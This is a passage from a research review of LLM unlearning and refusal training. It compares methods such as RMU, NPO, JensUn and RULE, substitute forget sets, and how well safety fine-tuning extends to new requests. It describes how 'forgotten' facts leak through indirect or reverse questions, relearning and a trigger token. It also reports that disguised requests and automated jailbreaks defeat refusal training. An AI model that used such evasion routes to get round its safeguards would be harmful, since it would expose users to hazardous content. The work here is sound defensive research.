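| JensUn++ | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 47.1 → 50.5 |

(JensUn and JensUn++ train the model towards a refusal, and are described below.)

After training on the cut-down version, direct questions recover only one of 25 facts from the RMU model. Adding indirect questions raises the total to 20, and reverse questions recover all 25. The corresponding counts for NPO are four, seven and 23. Someone who tested only with direct questions would have preferred RMU, even though it gives away far more than NPO when a user leaves out the name of the shuttle.

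NPO's high figure under reverse questions is expected, given its loss. The figure fell to zero when the training set included reverse questions. The share of facts known under direct or indirect questions also fell, from 28 to 12 per cent, although the model still hadn't trained on any indirect questions. Some of the forgetting therefore carried over to an unseen type of question, but the difference is only four facts out of 25.

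Peleg and colleagues conclude that the choice of training data matters at least as much as the choice of method. NPO's drop from 96 to 12 per cent of facts known supports this, though part of the drop comes from the way SUITE training pairs each retain question with a forget question in the same format. Without that pairing, NPO leaves 28 per cent of facts known and gradient difference leaves 40 per cent. Peleg and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its results on the Challenger topic, so the figures for that topic probably overstate how well the methods work. When they unlearned all four topics one after another with the same settings, NPO left 29 per cent of the facts known.

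RMU gained almost nothing from the better data. Raising its learning rate tenfold didn't help, because the model still knew 76 per cent of the facts about the accident when its retain accuracy had dropped to 18.8 per cent and its MMLU score to 23.5, slightly below chance. Peleg and colleagues varied only the learning rate and the loss weights, so another choice of layer might do better. RMU may also be poorly suited to short questions, because Li and colleagues developed it for long passages of technical text.

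### The letters in "Challenger"

The previous section described a hypothetical model that withholds answers whenever the word "Challenger" appears. RMU produced something very close to this. One of SUITE's lexical questions asks which letter is the first to appear a second time in the word "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L. After RMU training on the cut-down version, the model just repeated the word "Answer". The NPO model answered C, and the JensUn model replied that no letter appears twice. Only the JensUn++ model still answered L.

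A model unlearned with RMU produced gibberish in response to each of ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger". When the experimenters wrote "challenger" with a small c, it gave readable answers to all ten, though often wrong ones. The capitalised token apparently triggered the gibberish, regardless of what the question was about.

The same trigger would explain RMU's under-forgetting, since the indirect and reverse questions don't contain the word. But it can't be the full explanation. The SUITE training set includes harmless questions about "Challenger", which should discourage the shortcut, and RMU still left 96 per cent of the facts known under reverse questions.

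A single spelling question also proves little about the other methods. The original model answered it correctly when the word was in lower case, but the JensUn++ model did not. The tier 0 questions give better evidence of over-forgetting. The original model answered 44 per cent of them correctly. After training on the cut-down version, the figure was 16 per cent for NPO and zero for RMU, gradient difference, JensUn and JensUn++. The JensUn++ model refused to give the year of the shuttle's first flight. None of the cut-down version's retain questions were about the shuttle itself, so nothing in the training data distinguished the shuttle from its accident. When the retain set included some tier 0 questions, JensUn++ kept 36 per cent.

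### Scoring the worst case

In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) created the earlier dataset that the cut-down version imitates. They wrote 100 open-ended questions on five less prominent historical topics and paraphrased each one 15 times. They count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every version. Compared with asking once, this raised the share of known facts by 31 percentage points for the original model and by up to 43 points for unlearned models. Some rise is inevitable when a model gets more chances to answer (the section on evaluation designs covers the arithmetic), but a rise of 43 points means that unlearned models could still give many supposedly forgotten facts when the question was reworded.

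Singh and colleagues also used a language model to judge answers, in place of the usual score, ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with the expected one, so it can mark a correct answer as forgotten because the model worded it differently. The language model's judgments agreed closely with people's.

Under these stricter rules, 76 per cent of the facts counted as known in the original model, 12 per cent after RMU and 6 per cent after NPO. But NPO also lowered retain accuracy from 60.1 to 44.8 per cent, while RMU barely lowered it. RMU's low score is consistent with the SUITE results, because RMU does badly on reverse and indirect questions, and nearly all of the questions here, like their paraphrases, are direct.

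The method that Singh and colleagues propose, JensUn, trains the model to reply "No idea" to forget questions. It measures the distance between the model's output and that reply with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The advantage of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is that its gradient is much smaller at the start of training. Let q be the probability the model gives to the next token of the refusal, which is tiny at first. The gradient with respect to the model's raw output scores has size 2(1 − q) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q) with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For q = 0.001, these are about 2 and 0.007.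 The retain loss has no gradient at the start because the model hasn't drifted yet, so nothing counteracts the damage from a large forget gradient.

After unlearning with JensUn, the model could not correctly give any of the 100 facts, even in the worst case, and its accuracy on the retain set fell only from 60.1 to 56.0 per cent. JensUn did less well on RWKU, which uses paragraphs about famous people as the forget set and tests with questions. After unlearning ten people at once, the model could still give 6 per cent of the facts when asked ordinary questions and 16 per cent when given fill-in-the-blank sentences. With NPO, the figures were 50 and 55 per cent respectively.

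### Refusing partway through an answer

JensUn++, from Peleg and colleagues, keeps the same divergence but changes the training examples. In half of them, the refusal starts immediately. The others begin with part of the true answer and then switch to the refusal, so the model learns to stop even after it has started to reveal the fact. Without these interrupted answers, the model still answered at least one question correctly for 48 per cent of the Challenger facts. Its training loss had fallen below one millionth, so by the developer's own measure it had learned its task almost perfectly. The training examples had again underspecified the intended behaviour, even though the developer had the full set of facts.

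The method does well on questions it never trained on when the interrupted answers are included. Peleg and colleagues unlearned the four topics in turn from Llama-3.2-3B, Ministral-3-3B and Qwen3.5-9B. In each case 3 of the 100 facts were still known, compared with 14, 4 and 2 for JensUn. The method's main advantage over JensUn was that its refusals were readable, whereas 73 to 92 per cent of JensUn's replies to forget questions were gibberish. French and Spanish questions, role-playing and other attempts to get round the restriction raised the share of known facts by at most two percentage points for any method, so the indirect and reverse questions had already brought out nearly everything that those attempts could.

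This success should be treated with caution because the same group designed the test, the training data and the winning method. Accuracy on tier 0 also still fell by 2.7 to 9.4 points. The ranking of the methods varied too. On Qwen, JensUn left fewer facts known than the winning method did, both when the experimenters unlearned the four topics one after another and when they unlearned them all at once (4 per cent against 10).

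It is also unclear how much JensUn++ removes and how much it hides. Peleg and colleagues took the models that had unlearned all four topics at once and trained them further on the retain questions. The share of forbidden facts the models knew rose from 8 to 11 per cent on Llama, from 10 to 12 on Qwen and from 0 to 23 on Ministral. The retain questions contain none of these facts, so the Ministral model must still have held them in some form.

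### Facts learned in several wordings

The models in these experiments learned their facts from huge text collections, in wordings nobody has recorded. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, controlled the wording by teaching models invented facts. Their main dataset has 862 facts about 100 fictitious people, such as who someone's father is, and they also used the invented authors from TOFU. Some models learned each fact from a single description, and others from several paraphrases.

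They then unlearned some of the facts with gradient ascent or with task vectors. In the task-vector method, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model until it over-memorises the forget set, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original model. The test used wordings the models had never seen. One of the two reported scores is 0.5 when a model loses the target facts and the other facts at the same rate, and higher when the forgetting is more selective.

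Facts learned in several wordings were easier to unlearn. Wu and colleagues count 44 of 48 comparisons in which models that learned from paraphrases did as well as or better than models that learned from single descriptions. The differences are often small, and a few favour single descriptions. With gradient ascent on the original training text, Gemma2-2B scored 0.60 after learning from paraphrases and 0.52 after learning from single descriptions. With task vectors and several new wordings, Llama3-8B scored 0.66 after learning from paraphrases and 0.68 after learning from single descriptions.

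One plausible explanation is that a model trained on several wordings of a fact stores it in a form they all share, so weakening it under one wording weakens it under the others. A model trained on a single description may have memorised little more than that particular sentence. The test probabilities fit this explanation. Llama2-7B gave the right completion in an unseen wording an average probability of 0.68 after training on paraphrases and 0.47 after training on single descriptions. But Wu and colleagues didn't examine how the models stored the facts.

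They had much less success when the models learned from short biographies that ran many facts together. On the dataset of fictitious people, scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.61, with most near 0.5, so unlearning damaged the facts it should have spared about as much as its targets. Scores rose by 0.02 to 0.13 when the forget set covered everything about 12 people, so that no biography contained both kinds of fact. They rose by 0.09 to 0.14 when each biography was a list of separate sentences. Ordinary prose is more like the original biographies. A textbook chapter, for example, will often mix material that a developer wants to remove with material that students need, which suggests that selective unlearning will be harder there than in tests with one fact per sentence.

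Among the models that learned from paraphrases, gradient ascent on several newly written descriptions scored higher than on the original text in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. This is somewhat encouraging for a developer who knows the forbidden facts but not the documents the model learned them from. (The next section covers training on rewritten forget sets.) All of this evidence comes from applying two fairly crude unlearning methods to models fine-tuned on invented facts. The effect of wording on unlearning knowledge acquired in pre-training is still untested.

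### Deducing what the model has forgotten

An indirect question retrieves a fact that the model still stores. But even when a fact is gone from the weights, the model may be able to deduce it from others that remain. For example, a model that no longer stores the fact that Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff could calculate it from the clock times of the two events. Similarly, a model that has lost the name of a man's father could infer it from the name of the man's brother and the name of that brother's father.

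There is less experimental evidence on indirect questions than on rewording. Peleg and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues, *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, which found that models can still infer forgotten facts from correlated information they retain. The paper covers only the relations in YAGO, a public database of facts about people, places and the like, so it doesn't show how often this happens with technical knowledge.

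A better forget loss alone can't stop a model from deducing a forgotten fact. If the premises are harmless and useful, the retain loss protects them, so the model keeps everything it needs to work out the answer. The developer then has to remove some of the premises, which is over-forgetting, or accept that a capable model can rebuild the fact. The connections between technical facts may help forgetting to spread, as suggested earlier, but they also give the model more ways to reconstruct what it has lost.

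### Can refusal spread from a few questions?

One response is to block a whole subject instead of a list of facts. A model that declines to discuss a person at all also won't reveal what it could deduce about them. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *RULE* that reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own replies and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely, can achieve this from a small number of examples.

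RULE starts with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to refuse a small set of questions about a person such as Stephen King. Zhang and colleagues then add boundary questions, which are nearly the same but name a permitted person, such as J. K. Rowling. During reinforcement learning, a reply to a forbidden question earns half its reward for refusing and half for mentioning the forbidden person. A reply to a boundary question earns half for not refusing and half for resembling the original model's answer. The method uses about 12 per cent as much forget text and 8 per cent as much retain text as competing methods.

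The table gives average ROUGE-L scores on RWKU for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as percentages. Lower scores are better in the three middle columns. GRPO and Reinforce++ are reinforcement-learning algorithms. The NPO result is for a version without a retain loss.

| Method | Fill in the blank | Ordinary questions | Adversarial questions | Permitted neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.6 | 70.3 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
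| NPO | 46.6 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 75.1 |
| Refusal fine-tuning only | 77.1 | 43.0 | 51.2 | 77.4 |
| RULE with GRPO | 28.0 | 16.8 | 38.3 | 73.7 |
| RULE with Reinforce++ | 20.2 | 12.6 | 35.0 | 64.2 |

After refusal fine-tuning alone, the model often refused ordinary questions but still completed fill-in-the-blank sentences almost as well as before. Reinforcement learning then lowered the fill-in-the-blank scores from 77.1 to between 20 and 31, depending on the algorithm. Refusal therefore spread to a form of question that fine-tuning had hardly affected, with far less data than NPO used.

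RULE has no real advantage over NPO on the adversarial questions, which include rephrasings and translations and best test whether refusal survives a change of wording. RULE scores between 35.0 and 38.3 on them and NPO scores 35.3, though RULE easily beats NPO elsewhere. The variant that forgets most also loses most on permitted neighbours, where its score falls from 87.6 to 64.2.

The scoring also favours RULE, because a refusal shares almost no words with the expected answer and so gets a ROUGE-L score near zero, even if the model would reveal the fact when asked a different question. The scores are averages, too. When Singh and colleagues applied worst-case scoring to other unlearned models on RWKU, the share of facts counted as known rose by 6 to 28 points, and RULE's figures would probably rise as well.

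The boundary questions differ from the forbidden ones mainly in the name, and training rewards the model for repeating the forbidden name, which strongly encourages it to use the name to decide what to refuse. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the boundary questions with questions about an unrelated person, the model refused almost everything, and its score on permitted neighbours dropped to 23.6. Deciding by name is mostly the right rule for RWKU, because the forbidden domain is defined as whatever concerns that person. A few questions can represent the rest because nearly all of them contain the same name. Hazardous knowledge in biology or chemistry has no such label, and a developer who can't see the forbidden material can't write boundary questions that differ from it only in the respect that matters.

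## Can substitute data replace a forget set that cannot be obtained?

A developer who can't hold the forbidden text has to build the forget set from something else. The substitute might be a damaged or reworded copy that somebody else supplies, a textbook that a language model writes when given only the name of the subject, or the restricted model's own answers about the subject. A faithfully reworded copy contains the same facts as the original, but a generated textbook contains only the facts that the language model has learned and includes.

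### Damaged and reworded copies

In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) altered the biology papers in the WMDP forget set by hiding a random share of the tokens or having a model rewrite each passage without adding information. In some versions the rewrite also added a watermark, a hidden pattern of word choice that identifies text as machine-written. They used each version to apply RMU to Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and tested the resulting models on the ordinary WMDP biology questions, where guessing scores 25 per cent.

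| Forget text | WMDP biology (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.9 | 58.1 |
| Original papers | 32.3 | 56.9 |
| 30 per cent of tokens hidden | 33.8 | 56.3 |
| Reworded | 31.4 | 56.8 |
| Reworded, first watermark | 31.3 | 56.9 |
| Reworded, second watermark | 32.2 | 56.8 |

The altered versions worked about as well as the originals. Unlearning got noticeably weaker only when more than about 30 per cent of the tokens were missing, or when the watermark was strong enough to garble the text. One heavily watermarked passage begins "Peptids is like very important for signal thing", and unlearning with text of that quality left the biology score at 37.6 per cent.

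A second test used NPO to remove the Harry Potter novels from a model that had memorised them. The model's score on questions about the books fell from 59.4 to 1.2 or less with every version of the text. In this test, however, the model lost more of the knowledge it should have kept when the forget set was reworded. Its score on that knowledge fell from 66.9 to 50.7 with the reworded text and to 57.2 with the original.

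Wang and colleagues conclude that unlearning follows "deep semantic cues rather than shallow lexical patterns". They used another model, o3-mini, to pick out each passage's words about biology, chemistry or disease. The reworded text kept 94.5 per cent of these words, and a forget set containing only such words worked about as well as the full text.

I think this evidence points the other way, if anything.

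A list of technical words worked as a substitute even though it states no facts, which suggests that vocabulary matters more than meaning. The rewrites preserved both, so they can't show which matters more. An experimenter could separate the two by testing one version that gives the same facts in plain words and another that uses the same technical terms to say something unrelated, but Wang and colleagues tried neither.

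They also found that models trained on altered text failed on nearly the same questions as the model trained on the originals. When at least one of the two models being compared got a question wrong, both did more than 93 per cent of the time. That figure would be only about 52 per cent if each model failed on a random 68 per cent of questions, so chance doesn't explain the overlap. But a model with scrambled activations may favour one answer letter whatever the question, and two models that favoured the same letter would fail on the same questions without having lost the same facts.

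The masking result is also of limited use for working from redacted documents. Wang and colleagues hid tokens at random, so about 89 per cent of the biological and chemical terms remained visible, whereas a censor would remove exactly those terms.

### A textbook from a domain name

Zhu and colleagues start with only a name, such as "biosecurity". They ask GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, for ten subdomains. For each subdomain, the model writes 20 bullet points at each of four reader levels (elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD), or 800 in total. It then writes five chapters on each bullet point. The researchers split the resulting 4,000 chapters into sentences and keep the 20,000 longest as the forget set.

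They compared this textbook with the expert-selected papers from WMDP, with biology text filtered from a general training corpus, and with 20,000 short facts that GPT-4o-mini listed when prompted with the keyword. Besides RMU, they tested representation rerouting (RR), which also disrupts activations, and erasure of language memory (ELM), which changes the text a model produces about a subject. For each combination, they averaged the results from the three settings that best balanced forgetting and general ability. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the WMDP biology questions.

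| Model and method | Before | Expert papers | Textbook | Filtered text | Listed facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RMU | 67.5 | 30.9 | 30.9 | 31.7 | 45.7 |
| Mistral-7B, RR | 67.5 | 28.0 | 31.8 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Mistral-7B, ELM | 67.5 | 32.3 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 52.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 71.0 | 27.8 | 49.2 | 56.7 | 71.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, RR | 71.0 | 29.2 | 37.7 | 26.8 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, ELM | 71.0 | 56.7 | 45.0 | 39.6 | 51.3 |

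On Mistral, the textbook removes nearly as much knowledge as the expert papers. On Llama-3 with RMU, it removes only about half as much, and the listed facts remove nothing. The filtered text sometimes gives the lowest score, but it also does serious damage to general knowledge. With RR on Mistral, it lowered the MMLU score from 59.6 to 28.6 per cent, close to the level of guessing.

It is surprising that the textbook works at all, given that one sample passage recommends consulting indigenous peoples about biosecurity policy and another tells young readers that tea is a big part of daily life in many Asian cultures. It also worked without much damage to biology knowledge in general. With RR on Llama-3, accuracy on college biology fell from 74.3 to 73.4 per cent with the textbook, but to 57.6 per cent with the expert papers. The textbook left more of the target knowledge in place than the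 papers did, but it did less harm to related knowledge that the model was allowed to keep.

The expert papers may do better because they contain answer keywords for nearly all the biology questions, as the first section described. A biosecurity textbook for schoolchildren probably contains far fewer. If that is the reason, a forget set does better on WMDP partly because it shares words with the test. WMDP is also a proxy, so these experiments show how well one substitute can stand in for another. They don't measure what happens to the more dangerous knowledge that WMDP leaves out.

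Real text from a related source can be a worse substitute than synthetic text. For cybersecurity, Zhu and colleagues tried a forget set from earlier research, made up of write-ups from hacking competitions. When they applied RMU to Mistral with this set, the score on cybersecurity questions fell from 41.5 to 27.0 per cent, but accuracy on school-level maths problems also fell, from 50.2 to 4.5 per cent. With the synthetic textbook, the cybersecurity score fell to 24.4 per cent and maths accuracy only to 48.7 per cent.

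### Better than the original?

For the Harry Potter novels, synthetic text worked even better than excerpts from the books. Zhu and colleagues used RMU to make Llama-3 unlearn the novels, then tested it on multiple-choice questions about them. Accuracy fell from 75.6 to 36.8 per cent with the excerpts and to 26.2 per cent with the synthetic textbook. Maths accuracy fell from 75.3 to 20.6 per cent with the excerpts, but only to 73.3 per cent with the textbook.

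A likely explanation is that most sentences in a novel are ordinary English, so training a model to fail on them damages its general abilities without removing much of what it knows about Hogwarts. A textbook about the books mentions the characters, spells and places that the test covers in nearly every sentence. This result is encouraging for a developer who wants a model to forget the contents of a copyrighted text but lacks the text itself. It is weaker evidence for classified or unpublished material, because GPT-4o-mini evidently knows the Harry Potter stories very well.

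Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the textbook's success to its variety. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, a score for how much the generated texts share word sequences (lower means more varied). Removing steps from the procedure made the text more repetitive in all three domains. For Harry Potter, cutting every intermediate step raised Self-BLEU from 0.78 to 0.91 and lowered the combined score for forgetting and general ability from 28.1 to 21.7.

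The link between variety and better results is much weaker elsewhere. In cybersecurity, the combined score stayed between 16.9 and 17.8 regardless of which step was removed. In biosecurity, the full procedure had the best average, but the simplest version came second despite being the most repetitive. With RMU, the simplest text made both models forget more than the full textbook did, leaving Mistral at 25.1 per cent instead of 30.9 and Llama-3 at 40.9 instead of 49.2. With RR, the simplest text made Llama-3 forget less, leaving it at 64.1 per cent instead of 37.7. Removing a step also changes what the text is about, so even the comparisons that favour variety don't isolate its effect.

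### Letting the restricted model write the text

If the aim is to remove what a particular model knows, that model is an obvious source of substitute data. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a method called BiForget. The target model first lists concepts in the domain, then writes short passages about each one until new passages add little variety. A second stage uses adversarial prompts to draw out material that ordinary requests miss. It also collects questions and answers to which the model assigns unusually high probability, a sign of memorisation.

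They tested the result on Llama-3-8B and repeated the comparison between expert papers and the textbook. Their biology scores, taken together with those of Zhu and colleagues, show that such comparisons are unstable.

| Method and study | Expert papers | Textbook | BiForget |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, Zhu and colleagues | 27.8 | 49.2 | not tested |
| RMU, Xu and colleagues | 28.4 | 33.0 | 26.5 |
| ELM, Zhu and colleagues | 56.7 | 45.0 | not tested |
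| ELM, Xu and colleagues | 32.2 | 60.2 | 29.3 |

With ELM, the two studies disagree about whether the textbook or the expert papers work better. With RMU, Xu and colleagues found that the textbook caused much more forgetting, but the model's MMLU score fell from 63.8 to 45.0 per cent. Zhu and colleagues reported almost no general damage with RMU. The choice of settings can evidently matter as much as the choice of text, and accuracy on a forget set means little unless the general damage is reported too.

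BiForget nevertheless did well in this comparison. With RMU, it lowered the biology score slightly more than the expert papers did and kept MMLU at 62.7 per cent, using well under half as much text. On Harry Potter, using NPO with a retain term, the score for knowledge of the books ended between 12.4 and 12.8 whether the forget set was the novels, the textbook or BiForget's text. The score for retained knowledge was highest with BiForget's text, at 20.8, compared with 14.5 for the novels and 9.3 for the textbook. A model retrained without the books scored 74.5 on retained knowledge, so all three forget sets did severe damage.

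These experiments also give little evidence that variety explains the results. The expert biology papers were the least varied of the five forget sets by Xu and colleagues' measure, which compares meanings instead of word sequences, and their text was the furthest from the word "biosecurity". They still outperformed every substitute except BiForget under RMU. The listed facts were more varied than the textbook but removed almost nothing.

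Xu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to prefer the target model's own text. Let p_f be the distribution of the real forbidden text and q that of the substitute. If the gradient changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two texts, then

$$\lVert g(q) - g_f\rVert \le L\,W_1(q, p_f)$$

Here g_f and g(q) are the average gradients on the real text and on the substitute, and W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that texts in one distribution would have to move to match the other. This part of the argument is sound under its assumption. The paper then argues that a model trained on the forbidden text will write text closer to it than an outside model would, so its gradient error will be smaller. But the closeness is an assumption, and a smaller upper bound on the error doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

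### Eliciting one fact at a time

A passage about a person may mix facts the model knows with phrases it would write about anyone. Kim and colleagues therefore break the model's knowledge into single facts, in a procedure called CONFS, short for "confession to forget set". It works as follows:

1. The target model receives only the name of a person and states what it knows, five times over.
2. GPT-4o turns the statements into triplets of subject, relation and object, such as a person, "education" and the name of a university. It splits any triplet that contains several facts.
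3. Where an object has details of its own, the procedure asks the target model for them. If the model names a book, for example, the next question may ask when the book came out.
4. GPT-4o writes a question for each fact.
5. The target model answers each question five times. If the answers contradict the original claim too often, the procedure discards the fact as a probable invention.

GPT-4o supplies the structure and is told to add no knowledge of its own. Replacing it with either of two small open models made little difference to the quality of the forget set.

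Kim and colleagues tested CONFS on the invented authors from TOFU, where they could compare its output with the facts the model had learned. Of the facts CONFS produced, 46 per cent were among those the model had learned. This precision compared with 32 per cent for free text written by the target model and 9 per cent for unstructured recall. Follow-up questions in the third step raised recall, the share of the learned facts that CONFS found, while the consistency check raised precision and made its output smaller.

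The precision of 46 per cent is low partly because Kim and colleagues want to remove whatever the model consistently discloses, even when it is false, since a user who asks would still receive it. This is sensible for a privacy complaint, but for hazardous knowledge it may waste effort removing errors that help nobody.

The next table gives the average probability of correct answers about the authors to be forgotten, and then about the authors to be kept. Both started at 0.99.

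| Source of the forget set | Gradient difference | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| The real training facts | 0.45 / 0.84 | 0.32 / 0.35 |
| CONFS | 0.52 / 0.78 | 0.44 / 0.68 |
| Free text by the target model | 0.63 / 0.77 | 0.63 / 0.58 |
| Unstructured recall | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.56 / 0.45 |

With gradient difference, the real facts gave the most selective forgetting, followed by CONFS. With NPO, the real facts lowered both probabilities almost equally, so CONFS was more selective, though it also forgot less. With both methods, CONFS separated the two groups of authors better than the other substitutes did.

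The free text in the table imitates the method of RWKU, which chooses 200 people from those with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages and has the target model write about each one to produce a forget set. When Kim and colleagues replaced that text with CONFS for the first ten people, forgetting improved under gradient ascent, NPO and refusal training, while scores on neighbouring knowledge stayed about the same.

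However structured it is, elicitation finds only what the model will state, and a model that already refuses questions about a subject may state very little. The model will probably retain any facts that elicitation misses, since Kim and colleagues found that forgetting barely spread to omitted facts. They also restrict their claims to facts about people and other entities, leaving for future work the procedural knowledge that makes up much of the danger in biology and chemistry.

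### Unlearning by subtraction

In one situation a developer needs no forget set at all. Suppose a company trained on n examples, saved the average gradient over all of them, and then deleted n_f examples that it may no longer hold. If it still has the other n_r, it can work out the missing gradient by subtraction:

$$g_{\text{forget}} = \frac{n\,g_{\text{all}} - n_r\,g_{\text{retain}}}{n_f}$$

This calculation uses no substitute data, so it avoids the errors a poor proxy would introduce. But it holds only at the weights where the company saved the gradient. If the deleted examples were one in a million, any error in the saved average gradient becomes a million times larger in the result. The company must also have once held the forbidden examples and known which they were. The method could therefore help with a customer's deletion request, but not with hazardous passages that nobody has identified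 in a developer's web-scale training data.

### Why rewording works and indirect questions fail

The success of reworded forget sets is compatible with the SUITE results, in which a model treated with RMU didn't reveal a fact when asked directly but did when asked indirectly. Wang and colleagues changed the training text and kept the test the same, whereas SUITE changes the test questions, so a model can pass the first kind of experiment and fail the second.

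A trigger word, like "Challenger" in the SUITE experiments, could explain both results. Reworded papers keep nearly all of the original technical terms, so a model trained on them would learn the same triggers. Those terms also appear in the WMDP questions but not in indirect questions. This explanation fits the success of the bare word lists too, but nobody has tested it directly by putting indirect questions to models trained on reworded papers.

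Good results with paraphrased forget sets don't show that a forget set on one pathogen would also work for another. Every paraphrase of a passage targets the same stored facts, whereas a related topic involves additional facts that the passage doesn't contain.

### When the writer lacks the knowledge

Synthetic text has worked best where its author knew the subject, but knowing it wasn't enough. Zhu and colleagues had three models write the biosecurity textbook and used each version with RR. The figures are WMDP biology scores after unlearning.

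| Model to be restricted | Text by GPT-4o-mini | Text by Mistral-7B | Text by Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 31.8 | 27.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 37.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 |

Llama-3 answers more of the biology questions correctly than Mistral does, yet the textbook it wrote was the least effective for both Mistral and Llama-3 itself. Llama-3 may write about biosecurity more cautiously or in more general terms than the other models. Harry Potter gives little reason for caution, and text from all three models lowered scores on that topic to between 24 and 27 per cent.

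BiForget's cybersecurity results are the closest evidence on what happens when a model writes the substitute data but knows little about the subject. Llama-3 answered only 47.2 per cent of the cybersecurity questions correctly before unlearning. Unlearning with ELM lowered that score to 33.9 per cent when the forget set was text Llama-3 had written, and to 27.1 per cent when it was the expert text. On biology, Llama-3's own text had worked better than the expert text. Xu and colleagues attribute the weaker cybersecurity result to the model's limited knowledge of the domain, which is plausible, but one model and two subjects are too few to establish it.

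A writer of substitute data who doesn't know a forbidden fact can only leave it out or invent something in its place. Leaving it out doesn't remove the fact from the restricted model, and Kim and colleagues' experiments suggest that inventing a replacement mostly damages the model's other abilities. If the restricted model doesn't know the fact either, there is nothing to remove yet. The problem is difficult when the model knows something that no available writer does, which may become more common as developers try to restrict models more capable than the ones they use to write data.

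Only the restricted model can then write an adequate forget set, and doing so creates the dangerous or illegal collection that the developer was not supposed to have. An agency with legal access to the material could perhaps run the procedure on its own premises and return only the changed weights, but the developer would have to trust the restriction without having seen the data used to train it.

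## Does safety fine-tuning extend to requests it was not trained on?

Unlike unlearning, refusal training and classifiers only have to recognise a request. This may be easier for a developer who can't see the forbidden material, since a person can recognise a question about bomb design without knowing the answer. But the developer still has to convey which requests to block. They can train on examples of harmful requests, or write rules and train the model or a separate classifier to apply them.

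### Refusal training

For refusal training, a developer pairs harmful questions with refusals (the set D_h) and harmless questions with helpful answers (D_b). Fine-tuning then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_h}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_b}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The first term makes the model more likely to refuse harmful questions, and the second discourages it from refusing everything. Neither term refers to the harmful answer. If the model doesn't classify a new question as harmful, it will probably answer as it did before fine-tuning.

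Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in *Jailbroken* (2023) that safety training can fail to extend to new kinds of request because it covers a much smaller range of languages, formats and subjects than pre-training. A model can therefore understand and answer kinds of request that its safety training did not include, a problem they call mismatched generalisation. If they are right, refusals should fail mainly when a request takes an unusual form.

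In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety fine-tuning extends to requests it was not trained on. They randomly split 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety test, into 100 for training and 100 held out. They then fine-tuned two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and gave them each request both plainly and inside ten hand-written prompts designed to get past a refusal. The training data contained no disguised requests.

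They compared refusal training with methods that suppress harmful answers, some of which also train the model to refuse. RMU scrambles the activations, as described earlier. Circuit Breaker pushes the activations on harmful answers away from their original direction. Safe Unlearning adds an NPO term to ordinary refusal training. The table shows the percentage of requests that got harmful replies, with trained requests before each arrow and held-out requests after it.

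| Model and method | Plain requests | Disguised requests | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no defence | 63 → 67 | 73.2 → 74.2 | 2.8 |
| Mistral, refusal training | 25 → 34 | 23.2 → 27.3 | 5.6 |
| Mistral, RMU | 1 → 2 | 9.7 → 14.6 | 2.0 |
| Mistral, Circuit Breaker | 0 → 0 | 5.3 → 7.4 | 10.0 |
| Mistral, Safe Unlearning | 0 → 1 | 1.5 → 1.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama, no defence | 20 → 25 | 65.4 → 67.8 | 4.0 |
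| Llama, refusal training | 16 → 17 | 56.0 → 54.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama, RMU | 0 → 0 | 0.1 → 0.5 | 11.6 |
| Llama, Circuit Breaker | 0 → 0 | 4.0 → 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Llama, Safe Unlearning | 0 → 0 | 0.1 → 0.8 | 29.6 |

Held-out requests were only slightly harder to block than trained ones, including after refusal training. The form of a request was a bigger problem for refusal training than whether the model had trained on it. After refusal training, automated attacks that adapted their wording to the model, or forced the start of its reply, got harmful replies to 65 to 88 per cent of held-out requests and 63 to 93 per cent of trained ones. After Safe Unlearning, the highest figure for held-out requests was 26 per cent. This fits the 2023 hypothesis quite well, because disguising a request defeated refusal even on questions the model had trained on.

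The held-out requests were fairly close to the training data, though. HarmBench's designers made its requests distinct from one another, but a random split leaves the same broad kinds of harm in both the training and held-out sets. The experiment is therefore better evidence about new requests within familiar categories than about a category the developer left out.

### Why did suppression spread?

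Zhang and colleagues attribute this generalisation to similarities among harmful answers. In the original models, activations for harmful answers clustered together, away from those for harmless answers. The harmful answers also shared steps and phrases. For example, advice to use a false ID appeared in answers to both training and held-out requests, so suppressing it during training also suppressed it in answers to the held-out requests.

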